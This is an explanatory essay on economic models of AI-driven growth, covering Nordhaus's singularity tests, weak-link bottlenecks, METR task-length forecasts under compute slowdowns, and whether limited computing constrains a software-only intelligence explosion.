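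A simple example is an economy with a fixed workforce and two sectors, computing and everything else. Computing starts with 5 per cent of spending, and its productivity rises by 20 per cent a year, while productivity in everything else rises by 1 per cent. The ratio of spending on computing to spending on everything else is multiplied each year by (1.20 ÷ 1.01)^(σ−1), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. The ratio falls by 8 per cent a year if σ is 0.5, which makes the two complements, and rises by 9 per cent a year if σ is 1.5, which makes them substitutes.

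| Year | Computing's share if complements (σ = 0.5) | Growth of the economy | Computing's share if substitutes (σ = 1.5) | Growth of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 1.95% | 5.0% | 1.95% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 1.4% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 20 | 0.9% | 1.2% | 22.8% | 5.3% |

A 38-fold rise in computing productivity over 20 years raises total output by 33 per cent if computing and the rest of the economy are complements, and by 85 per cent if they are substitutes. If they are complements, even infinitely productive computing would have raised output by only 35 per cent.

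Since 1985, information technology (IT) has stayed between roughly 3 and 4.5 per cent of American GDP, even though the price of computing has fallen enormously. This steady share suggests an elasticity near 1. But people also found new uses for computers over those decades, which may have hidden a lower elasticity.

### Nordhaus's two routes to a singularity

The best-known test of whether computing could make the whole economy accelerate is *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* by the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2017). He defines a singularity as a point after which growth keeps accelerating, and dates it to when growth passes 20 per cent a year. He looks for two routes to it, through what people buy and through how companies produce.

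The demand-side route is the substitutes case in the table. If people spend more of their money on information as it gets cheaper, the economy's growth rises towards that of the information sector but can't exceed it, so Nordhaus does not count this as a true singularity. He tested whether spending shifts this way using 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose spending share slightly, as Baumol expected. These shifts have slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

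IT was a partial exception because its share of consumer spending rose while its prices fell. Computers made up about 2.0 per cent of spending in 2000, and their relative price fell by about 10 per cent a year. An elasticity of 1.25 would have raised that share to 2.6 per cent after a decade, which Nordhaus says is almost exactly what happened. But such a shift adds only about 0.06 percentage points to annual growth after ten years.

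The supply-side route has no such ceiling. Nordhaus assumes that the economy makes one product with labour *L* and information capital *K*, and that technical progress *A* makes each unit of capital more effective. Then

*growth of output = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L*

where α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by one per cent. In a competitive economy it equals capital's share of income.

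If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1, α falls towards zero as capital improves, and output per person eventually stops growing. If it is exactly 1, α stays the same and growth is steady. If it is above 1, α rises towards 1 and output becomes nearly proportional to *A* × *K*. People invest part of that output in more capital, so capital grows faster each time *A* rises. The growth rate then rises without limit, even though technology keeps improving at the same pace.

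Nordhaus simulated this with a constant workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and progress of 10 per cent a year that affects only capital. Growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. Workers' share of income falls towards zero, but their wages rise ever faster, by 200 per cent a year in year 80, because output is growing so quickly. Output growth passes 20 per cent a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 per cent.

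Capital's share of income takes so long to reach 80 per cent because an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 is only slightly above 1. The ratio of capital's income to labour's rises with effective capital per worker raised to the power (σ−1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity, so the exponent here is 0.2. Raising capital's share from a third to 80 per cent means raising that ratio eightfold, which requires effective capital per worker to grow by a factor of 8⁵, or about 33,000. With an elasticity of 2, a factor of 64 would be enough.

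AI computing power is growing far faster than capital does in the simulation, but it starts from a much smaller share of income. Suppose it now accounts for 1 per cent of income and keeps growing 2.6-fold a year relative to all other inputs. Its share would reach 80 per cent in about 31 years if the elasticity were 1.25, and in 12 to 13 years if it were 2. On present trends, spending on computing would exceed American GDP before either date.

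### What his tests found

The supply-side model predicts certain changes in the economy as a singularity approaches. Nordhaus checked for six of them in American data that mostly end around 2015.

| What should happen | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | About 1; studies range from 0.7 to 1.25 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
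| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, but 80% only around 2100 |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | The ratio of capital to output fell slowly after 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | It did, mainly through software and research | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Statistics are hiding fast productivity growth | No broad acceleration in the industries that use IT | Negative |

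The second test uses total factor productivity, the output the economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The last test checks a claim, made by people in Silicon Valley, that official statistics miss most of the benefit of new technology. If computers were improving much more than the statistics show, industries that buy them would seem to produce more from the same inputs. Nordhaus finds no broad sign of this up to 2014.

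The first test matters most for the theory and is the hardest to settle. Nordhaus's estimate for 1948–2014 is 1.08 if he assumes that technology favoured neither capital nor labour, and 0.66 if he allows for a steady bias towards one of them. For information capital alone, his estimates are above 1 over the long run, but only 0.6 for computers between 2000 and 2015.

He concludes that the singularity "is not near" and is probably about a century away, if it comes at all.

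Nordhaus's paper changed somewhat between the first draft, circulated in September 2015, and the article published in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* (Nordhaus 2021). The economist Robin Hanson's summary of the first draft, Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, mentions the elasticity separately from the six predictions and reports that the best estimates put it below 1. By 2017 the elasticity was one of the six tests, and its result was ambiguous. The published article's introduction, reprinted in Climateer Invest's *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), calls the conclusion "tentative" and adds that the tests can give early warning.

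### Whether the tests would give warning in time

Hanson points out that this is only one possible model of a singularity, but he thinks it sets a good standard because data can contradict its predictions. He asked whether anyone had a simple model of a singularity that fits the data better. In an online discussion of the paper *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant objected that the tests rely on a small amount of fairly short-term data and on strong assumptions about how technology changes, but still counted them as evidence against an early singularity.

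Tests on past data could detect an acceleration too late, but if growth accelerated as Nordhaus's model predicts, economists would notice decades before the singularity. If capital starts with a third of income and output growth starts at 5 per cent a year, growth in the model takes about 30 years to reach 10 per cent and a little over 20 more to reach 20 per cent.

But the elasticity is constant in the model. If new AI systems could suddenly replace workers in many more jobs, the elasticity would jump, but estimates based on decades of older data would barely change for years. Capital's share of income is also a poor warning sign. When companies automate more tasks, capital earns more, but if the automated products are complements to everything else, their falling prices reduce those earnings. The two effects can cancel out, so capital's share can stay flat while automation continues.

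More recent data show some acceleration. By official estimates, American output per hour grew by a little over 1 per cent a year in the 2010s and by more than 2 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025. That is still slower than the roughly 3 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004, the last time computers noticeably raised productivity. Most executives surveyed about AI have seen no effect on productivity at their companies. The 4.3 per cent growth rate in the third quarter of 2026 is for total output, not output per hour, and a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

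Capital's share has also kept rising. In late 2025, about 46 per cent of output in American businesses outside farming did not go to workers as income, up three or four percentage points from the mid-2010s. At Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 points a year, that share would reach 80 per cent near the end of the century, as he projected.

IT's share of investment has changed most. Spending on information-processing equipment and software was 4 per cent of GDP in 2025, or between a quarter and a third of all business investment, and its share of investment has probably risen since. IT's share of the capital stock will rise more slowly, because servers last only about six years.

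Companies invest according to what they expect to earn, so investment can rise long before output does. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue of $150 billion is less than half a per cent of American GDP. If it tripled in a year, the increase would equal about 0.9 per cent of GDP. It would add less than that to growth, because some customers are abroad and many companies use AI to replace something they used to buy.

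### The slowest tasks hold output back

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's argument to AI in 2017, treating production as a set of tasks instead of sectors. They showed that if tasks are complements, fully automating some of them raises output only by a limited amount, because output is still constrained by the remaining tasks, which economists call weak links.

In the strictest case, no task can stand in for another. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work, one hour in each of 100 tasks, and machines take over some of the tasks at no cost. Workers move to the tasks that remain, so output rises by a factor of

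*1 / (share of work that people still have to do)*

Automating half the tasks doubles output, automating 90 per cent raises it tenfold and automating 99 per cent raises it a hundredfold, so most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks. For the economy to grow by 20 per cent a year this way, automation would have to take over a sixth of the remaining human work every year, including work that is harder to automate than what came before.

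Charles Jones develops this argument further in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), noting that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. In the working-paper version, Jones therefore argues that growth will accelerate only once automation has removed the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. He still thinks acceleration is quite possible. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) agrees with him that the effect will be modest in the medium term.

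Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster in tasks that machines do than in tasks that people do. An earlier draft, quoted in a Marginal Revolution post of the same title (2026), put the gap at 5 points on a slightly different measure. Automating a task therefore has a lasting benefit, because productivity in that task then grows at the faster rate. If companies automated tasks that make up a tenth of the economy's costs, a gap of 3 points would initially add 0.3 points to annual growth, and less as those tasks got cheaper.

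Jones and Tonetti estimate that about half of past growth came from automation, according to a summary of their talk in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). They also asked what would happen if the United States had infinite software today. Software is about 2 per cent of GDP. In a simple version of their model, with an elasticity of 0.5 and the amount of everything else unchanged, output would rise by about 2 per cent (a factor of 1 ÷ 0.98). This result assumes that software is used only as it is today. Software that could run a laboratory or drive a lorry would improve tasks that are now part of other sectors.

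Jones and Tonetti's forecasts depend on how quickly companies automate such tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their results that output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040 in their fastest scenario, in which all machines improve as quickly as computer chips have. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. Weak links slow growth in all these cases, but the theory can't be used to predict how soon AI will be able to do the work involved.

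### From written code to released software

Weak links can be measured directly in software development, because AI has changed it more than almost any other work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who began using an AI tool with a similar developer who had been about equally active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing developers within the same year would have been less reliable, because many people who seem not to use AI use it privately.

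The tools came in three generations. The first completed lines as the programmer typed, the second wrote and edited code alongside the programmer, and the third could finish a task alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Stage of work | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
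| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. People still had to review the changes, combine them and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output at one stage and human effort at the next, so the two are strong complements.

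With an elasticity that low, more code soon adds little. If a release depends equally on code and human review, and review stays fixed, the standard formula for combining two inputs gives a 24 per cent rise in output from 2.8 times as much code, and only 26 per cent from unlimited code.

The researchers also looked at four large app marketplaces. New apps became more common from mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the marketplaces. More of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The data don't show whether the additional apps were poor or people needed more time to discover them.

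Counting releases may understate the benefit, since each release can now contain more improvements. The study also has no direct measure of quality, and it leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. The gains have grown with each generation of tools. Tools that complete lines of code raised releases by only 10 per cent. A tool that could review code reliably would remove part of the bottleneck, and the second and third generations may have begun to do this.

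A 30 per cent increase is still large for one industry. If all software production rose by that much, and software is 2 per cent of GDP, the direct gain would be about 0.6 per cent of GDP.

### If AI can do every task

Some people reply that a task is a weak link only while AI can't do it. Nordhaus makes a similar point about aircraft, where going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot and removing the last pilot makes it infinite. In 1965 the computer scientist and economist Herbert Simon predicted that computers would be able to do anything a person could do, but he expected productivity to rise without much acceleration. Nordhaus thinks productivity would probably accelerate greatly if computers could do all that.

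Full automation would remove slow human work from production. Machines could then build more machines, and the size of the workforce would no longer limit output. But even if AI could do all office work, physical tasks would still limit output until robots could do them at a reasonable cost. Companies would need factories, metals and electricity to build those robots in very large numbers. Machines also can't speed up every physical process. For example, AI could analyse the results of a medical trial faster, but it couldn't shorten the five years the trial spends following patients.

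Nordhaus is less worried about physical resources. He points out that the electricity needed for a calculation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a 1940s computer, and argues that the materials needed for other products could in theory shrink as fast as output grows. But a house or a meal has to suit a human body, so it cannot keep shrinking the way computer components can. The example is therefore weak evidence of how quickly the rest of the economy could grow.

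The reply also depends on people not minding whether a person or a machine does the work. Machines can already play chess better than any human, yet people still watch human champions. Nordhaus mentions caring for patients, reading bedtime stories and choosing presidential candidates among the tasks AI would have to take over. Many people would want a human to do these even if a machine could do them equally well.

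Such preferences would bring back the Baumol effect. Suppose people spend a tenth of their money on services they want only from humans, and productivity in those services never changes while productivity in everything else rises by 30 per cent a year. The economy grows by 27 per cent at first. If the two are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, human services take 60 per cent of spending after 20 years and growth has slowed to 12 per cent. By then people are 37 times richer. A taste for human work would eventually slow such a boom, but it could not hold growth down to its present pace if machines could do everything else.

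## What slower growth in computing would do to AI progress

AI companies use computing to train larger models and to run experiments to find better training methods. Both would slow if shortages or a loss of funding slowed the growth of computing. How much AI progress would slow depends on how far researchers, or AI systems doing their work, can make up for the shortfall in computing.

### Training runs and experiments

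With more computing, a company can train a larger model on more data, which has usually produced a more capable model. Researchers also use computing to test new training methods. Suppose a researcher thinks of a new way to filter training text. She trains small models with and without the filter, then repeats the comparison at larger scales, because some methods that help small models do nothing for large ones. If the filter works, the next full training run produces a more capable model with the same amount of computing.

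Denain and Wu point out that the final training run is only the last step in developing a model. Companies also use computing for experiments, for generating training data and for training models they never release. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to research and experiments. Serving customers took about half of OpenAI's total computing in 2025, a larger share than in 2024, so the computing that improves its models has grown more slowly than the total.

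### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can do. It pays skilled people to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task several times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people took. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which this chance is 50 per cent.

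METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so the horizon is a poor guide to how well an AI would do ordinary jobs.

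From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) calculated that at that rate, AI would take 4.8 years to go from the 39 minutes of OpenAI's o1 to a working month, about 167 hours. Counting from o1's release in December 2024, that would be around September 2029.

### Why task length might grow only as fast as computing

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of how that date would move if computing grew more slowly. The horizon in their model depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by the quality of the algorithms *A*:

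*horizon = F(A × C)*

Doubling the quality of the algorithms therefore helps as much as doubling the training compute. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use an amount of computing *E*:

*growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β*

Both λ and β are positive, so more experiments speed up progress, but better algorithms are harder to improve further. If experimental compute, *E*, stayed the same, each improvement would take longer than the last. Algorithms can keep improving at a steady rate only if *E^λ* grows as fast as *A^β*, so their growth rate settles at λ/β times that of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that it settles within months when computing grows as fast as it has.

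The last step is to find how the horizon responds to effective compute. Both the horizon and R&D computing grew at steady rates from 2018 or 2019 to 2025, which in this model is possible only if a one per cent increase in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage, γ. Then

*growth rate of horizon = γ × (growth rate of C + λ/β × growth rate of E)*

If training and experiments keep the same shares of R&D computing, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of R&D computing. With the paper's estimates of 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, the horizon grows about 3.4-fold a year if R&D computing grows fourfold a year (two doublings). If R&D computing only doubles each year, the horizon grows 1.85-fold, which is half as many doublings.

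### The test on Llama and Qwen

To check whether γ is constant, the researchers needed models that differed in training compute but not in algorithms. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, since each family includes several sizes trained in nearly the same way. They estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

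When horizon was plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales, the results fell along roughly straight lines with similar slopes. A single shared slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within the groups of results, or 95 per cent after a correction for models trained on too little or too much text for their size. A tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8.

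This supports the first equation over four orders of magnitude of training compute, but the lines flatten slightly at the top, and two families are a small sample. The test provides no evidence for the second equation, that algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute allows. The long-run trends don't settle that either, because two steadily growing quantities will look proportional whether or not one causes the other.

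### The projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues projected OpenAI's future computing from the company's own spending forecasts to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that computing per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. In their projection, OpenAI's computing grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly.

With slower growth in computing, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, it reaches that horizon seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them must happen after computing slows. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

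### What the model leaves out

In the main version of the model, computing is the only limit on research. The progress of a company with a fixed stock of chips would therefore fade, regardless of the number or skill of its researchers. This assumption rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms alone make AI progress accelerate. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the period before any such explosion.

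Accounting for growth in human researchers changes the result little. If OpenAI's research staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth rate of computing cuts the horizon's growth rate by about 45 per cent instead of 50. But if AI did research, effective research labour could grow much faster. By the same formula, it would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to make up for computing that doubled each year instead of quadrupling.

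### Faster progress since 2024

Horizons have since grown much faster than the model predicts. The online post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) calculates from METR's revised data that they have doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024, or roughly tenfold a year. Over the same period, growth in the computing power of chips sold slowed from sixfold a year to 2.5-fold.

The model concerns the R&D computing of leading developers, so chip sales are the wrong comparison. OpenAI's total computing rose from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. If the share used for R&D fell from 70 to 50 per cent in 2025, R&D computing grew about 3.2-fold that year, which is close to the old trend and far below tenfold.

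A shift from experiments to training can't explain much of the gap. Suppose training takes a tenth of R&D computing and grows fivefold a year, while computing for experiments grows threefold. By the formula above, the horizon's growth rate would be less than a fifth higher than if the mix had stayed the same, but the actual rate roughly doubled.

A change in the kind of training is a better explanation. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. Companies at first used little computing for this, so they could increase it many times over without raising their total computing much. According to the post, the boost should end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of that total. One commenter notes that horizons at 80 per cent reliability seem to have returned to their earlier rate of growth after the model o3.

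Newer AI models also use more computing to reason before they answer. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this inference computing from their model. A company could lengthen the time horizon by spending more on each task, even if its computing for training and experiments stopped growing. How much of the horizon's recent growth came from inference computing is in dispute. Customers would stop paying for more reasoning once it cost more than hiring a person to do the same task.

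AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and found that, by October 2026, the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

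That finding is hard to reconcile with a model in which only computing limits research, but the evidence for the finding is thin. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 times if the benchmark data include other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Experimental compute may also have grown faster than training compute. Anthropic's spending on computing roughly tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, although much of that computing served customers.

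Proportionality with a fixed ratio has therefore failed as a short-term forecast. The paper's dates also look too late. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If that model's horizon was 16 hours, a one-month horizon is 3.4 doublings away. Even at the old pace of seven months per doubling, AI would reach it in spring 2028, five years before the projected date.

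OpenAI has also raised its spending plans, committing about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. In the model, a company with twice the expected computing reaches each milestone about one doubling time sooner, but slower growth after 2028 would still delay the later milestones.

The larger claim, that AI progress would slow if growth in computing did, is untested because leading developers have not yet faced such a slowdown. Other models lead to different results. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that quadrupling the amount of research computing doubles the pace of progress. Under that assumption, if computing stopped growing, progress would continue at its present pace or faster, whereas in the model of Whitfill and colleagues it would fade. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in the other direction, where better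 algorithms help only if a company has enough training compute to use them. In that case, faster research could do little to make up for smaller training runs.

### Whether larger projects slow themselves down

Growth in computing could slow even without a shortage. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued that investors won't pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because a mistake would cost too much. They will pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, see how much revenue the resulting models bring in, and then decide on the next. Larger projects take longer, so investors wait longer for results before each decision.

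| Computing investment by one developer | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buying chips | half a year |
| $3 billion | a data centre | one to two years |
| $10–30 billion | a very large data centre or power plant | two to three years |
| $300 billion | a new leading-edge chip factory | four to five years |

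Edelman and Ho estimated that each tenfold increase in the scale of a computing cluster adds about a year to its lead time. When they made the estimate, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expected longer lead times to delay it to around 2035.

This forecast has not held so far. Companies have committed to purchases years ahead without waiting for the returns, and OpenAI plans to increase its spending more than 2.2-fold in 2026. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion campus in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to be the largest site by computing power in January 2028. The argument may still apply later in the decade, when growth depends on chip factories and power lines, which take longer to build than xAI's first large data centre, Colossus 1.

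The length of training runs has a separate limit. Epoch AI finds that runs have become 1.4 times as long each year since 2020 and will reach about nine months around 2027. A longer run than that is probably not worth the wait. If run length stopped growing and nothing else made up the difference, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

### How long the leading developers can outgrow the total

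A slowdown in chip production would not immediately affect the leading developers, because they can take computing from other users. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and xAI 0.6 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total in operation worldwide at about 16 million if chips take three months to install, so the five used 38 per cent. If installation takes six months, the total is 12 million and their share is about half.

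If the five developers' computing grew fourfold a year, the rate assumed earlier for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, while the total grew 2.6-fold, they would use all of it by spring 2028. They will have to slow down before that, since Google and Meta also need chips for search, advertising and cloud customers. One developer can outgrow the others for longer by renting from them, as Anthropic did when it rented all of xAI's Colossus 1. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the total, fourfold growth would require AI capex to more than double every year.

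The table shows how slower growth in R&D computing would affect horizons if both grew at the same rate, as they roughly did until 2025. It starts from a horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026. The last column assumes that horizons keep growing twice as fast as computing, as they have since 2024.

| Yearly growth in R&D computing | Horizon doubles every | One-month horizon | One-month horizon at the ratio since 2024 |
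|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (OpenAI's total in 2024 and 2025) | 6 months | end of 2027 | early 2027 |
| 2.5-fold (chip sales now) | 9 months | late 2028 | mid-2027 |
| 1.9-fold (middle case for chip output) | 13 months | end of 2029 | early 2028 |
| 1.5-fold (spending grows with GDP) | 20 months | late 2031 | early 2029 |

The dates in the lower rows are probably too late, because computing at the leading developers is still growing fast and would not slow for at least a year. Slower growth in computing may therefore have little effect on when AI can do month-long tasks like METR's. It matters more for longer tasks. For tasks that take a working year, the dates in the first and last rows are eight years apart at the old ratio.

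## Whether limited computing stops a software-only intelligence explosion

An AI company that could replace its researchers with AI could speed up its research without buying more chips. More efficient algorithms would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which would then find still more efficient algorithms. The statistician I. J. Good described such a loop in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". Shortages of memory, electricity or credit would not prevent a software-only explosion, because it needs no extra chips.

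The main objection to a software-only intelligence explosion is that researchers also need chips for their experiments. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips would have far more ideas than they could test. Whether this shortage would stop the explosion depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

### Research effort from labour and computing

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the question into a model. The quality of algorithms, *A*, improves each year by

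*improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ*

where *F* is research effort and θ is a constant. If φ is above 1, each percentage gain gets easier to find as algorithms improve. If φ is below 1, each gain gets harder to find. λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work.

Research effort combines the computing used for experiments, *K*, with labour, *L*:

*F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))*

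Here γ is the weight of computing and σ is the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour. Once AI can fully replace a researcher, *L* includes every AI researcher the company can run. If its chips can run 100,000 AI researchers, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms lets the same chips run 200,000.

Suppose labour rises a thousandfold while computing stays fixed, and the two have equal weights. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent inside the brackets is −1, and research effort is multiplied by 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1000), or about 2.0. With an elasticity of 2, the exponent is 0.5, and research effort is multiplied by (0.5 + 0.5 × √1000)², or about 266.

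| Elasticity | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit |
| 2 | 266 times | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu then work out when *A* would grow explosively, if everything except the algorithms stayed fixed. The condition depends on the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
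|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

If φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and the weights are equal, an elasticity above 1 gives a sum of 1.2, and progress explodes. With an elasticity of exactly 1, only half of λ counts, so the sum is 0.8 and progress slows down. Below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping, and only φ counts. An explosion would then require φ to be above 1, but in that case a fixed number of human researchers could have caused one without any AI. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 implausible, and studies of industries from farming to semiconductors have found that ideas get harder to find.

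An elasticity below 1 therefore rules out unlimited acceleration in this model but still allows a burst of faster progress. The burst could at most double the pace of research if the elasticity were 0.5, and could be very large if it were just below 1.

### What the laboratories' spending shows

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded when computing became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that minimises its costs chooses its mix of computing and staff so that

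*ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant*

where *H* is the number of staff, *w* their pay and *r* the price of computing. The more strongly companies shift towards computing as pay rises relative to its price, the higher the elasticity.

The data cover 27 firm-years (one firm-year is one company in one year) from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from the data firm PitchBook, pay from company accounts and job postings, and computing prices from the cost of renting the chips each company probably used. The estimated elasticity of substitution between computing and labour was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes.

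Another estimate assumes that an experiment is informative only if it is nearly as large as the company's biggest model. The computing input is then the number of such experiments the company can run, which is its research computing divided by the computing used to train that model. On this measure, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

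The estimates differ so much because computing became cheaper while the largest models grew. A company that bought more computing per employee may have been switching to the cheaper input, as we would expect if computing and employees are substitutes. But models grew faster than the price of computing fell, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. If the input is measured in such experiments, the company spent a growing share of its budget on something whose price was rising, as we would expect if the two are complements. To tell these explanations apart, economists would need data on companies that got cheaper computing without building larger models, or the reverse.

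One result supports the near-frontier measure. If raw computing were the right input, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but it fell from 2.58 to −0.10. This evidence is weak because Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research computing. They assumed that every company spent a third as much on research computing as on training in every year, based on The Information's report of OpenAI's spending in 2024.

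If the assumed ratio is wrong by a constant factor, the error changes only the constant in the equation and doesn't affect the estimates. But if the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, especially the near-frontier one. Assuming a fixed ratio means that every company runs the same number of near-frontier experiments each year, so that estimate depends mainly on changes in staff numbers. The assumed level of the ratio is also doubtful, because an Epoch AI estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024.

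The evidence for substitutes is also sensitive to how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them another way, the raw-computing estimate fell to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, the threshold that matters for an explosion. The estimate's margin of error does include 1.

### Getting more from each chip

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argues that limited computing does not put a hard limit on a software intelligence explosion, though he counts the need for experiments among the strongest arguments against one. Davidson calculates that with an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. A month's progress would then take a day, so progress could still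 accelerate dramatically despite a real bottleneck.

That cap depends on how much computing matters today. If computing and research labor have equal weights, it is 2⁵, or 32. But researchers' pay was only about a third of the cost of developing models, according to a 2024 Epoch AI estimate. If that gives computing a weight of two thirds, the cap falls to 1.5⁵, or about 8.

History gives some reason to doubt that the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers is very low. Computing per researcher has risen enormously since 2014, and if the elasticity were 0.5, the shortage of researchers should have become a hard limit by now. This argument is weaker if progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, which has grown much less than raw computing.

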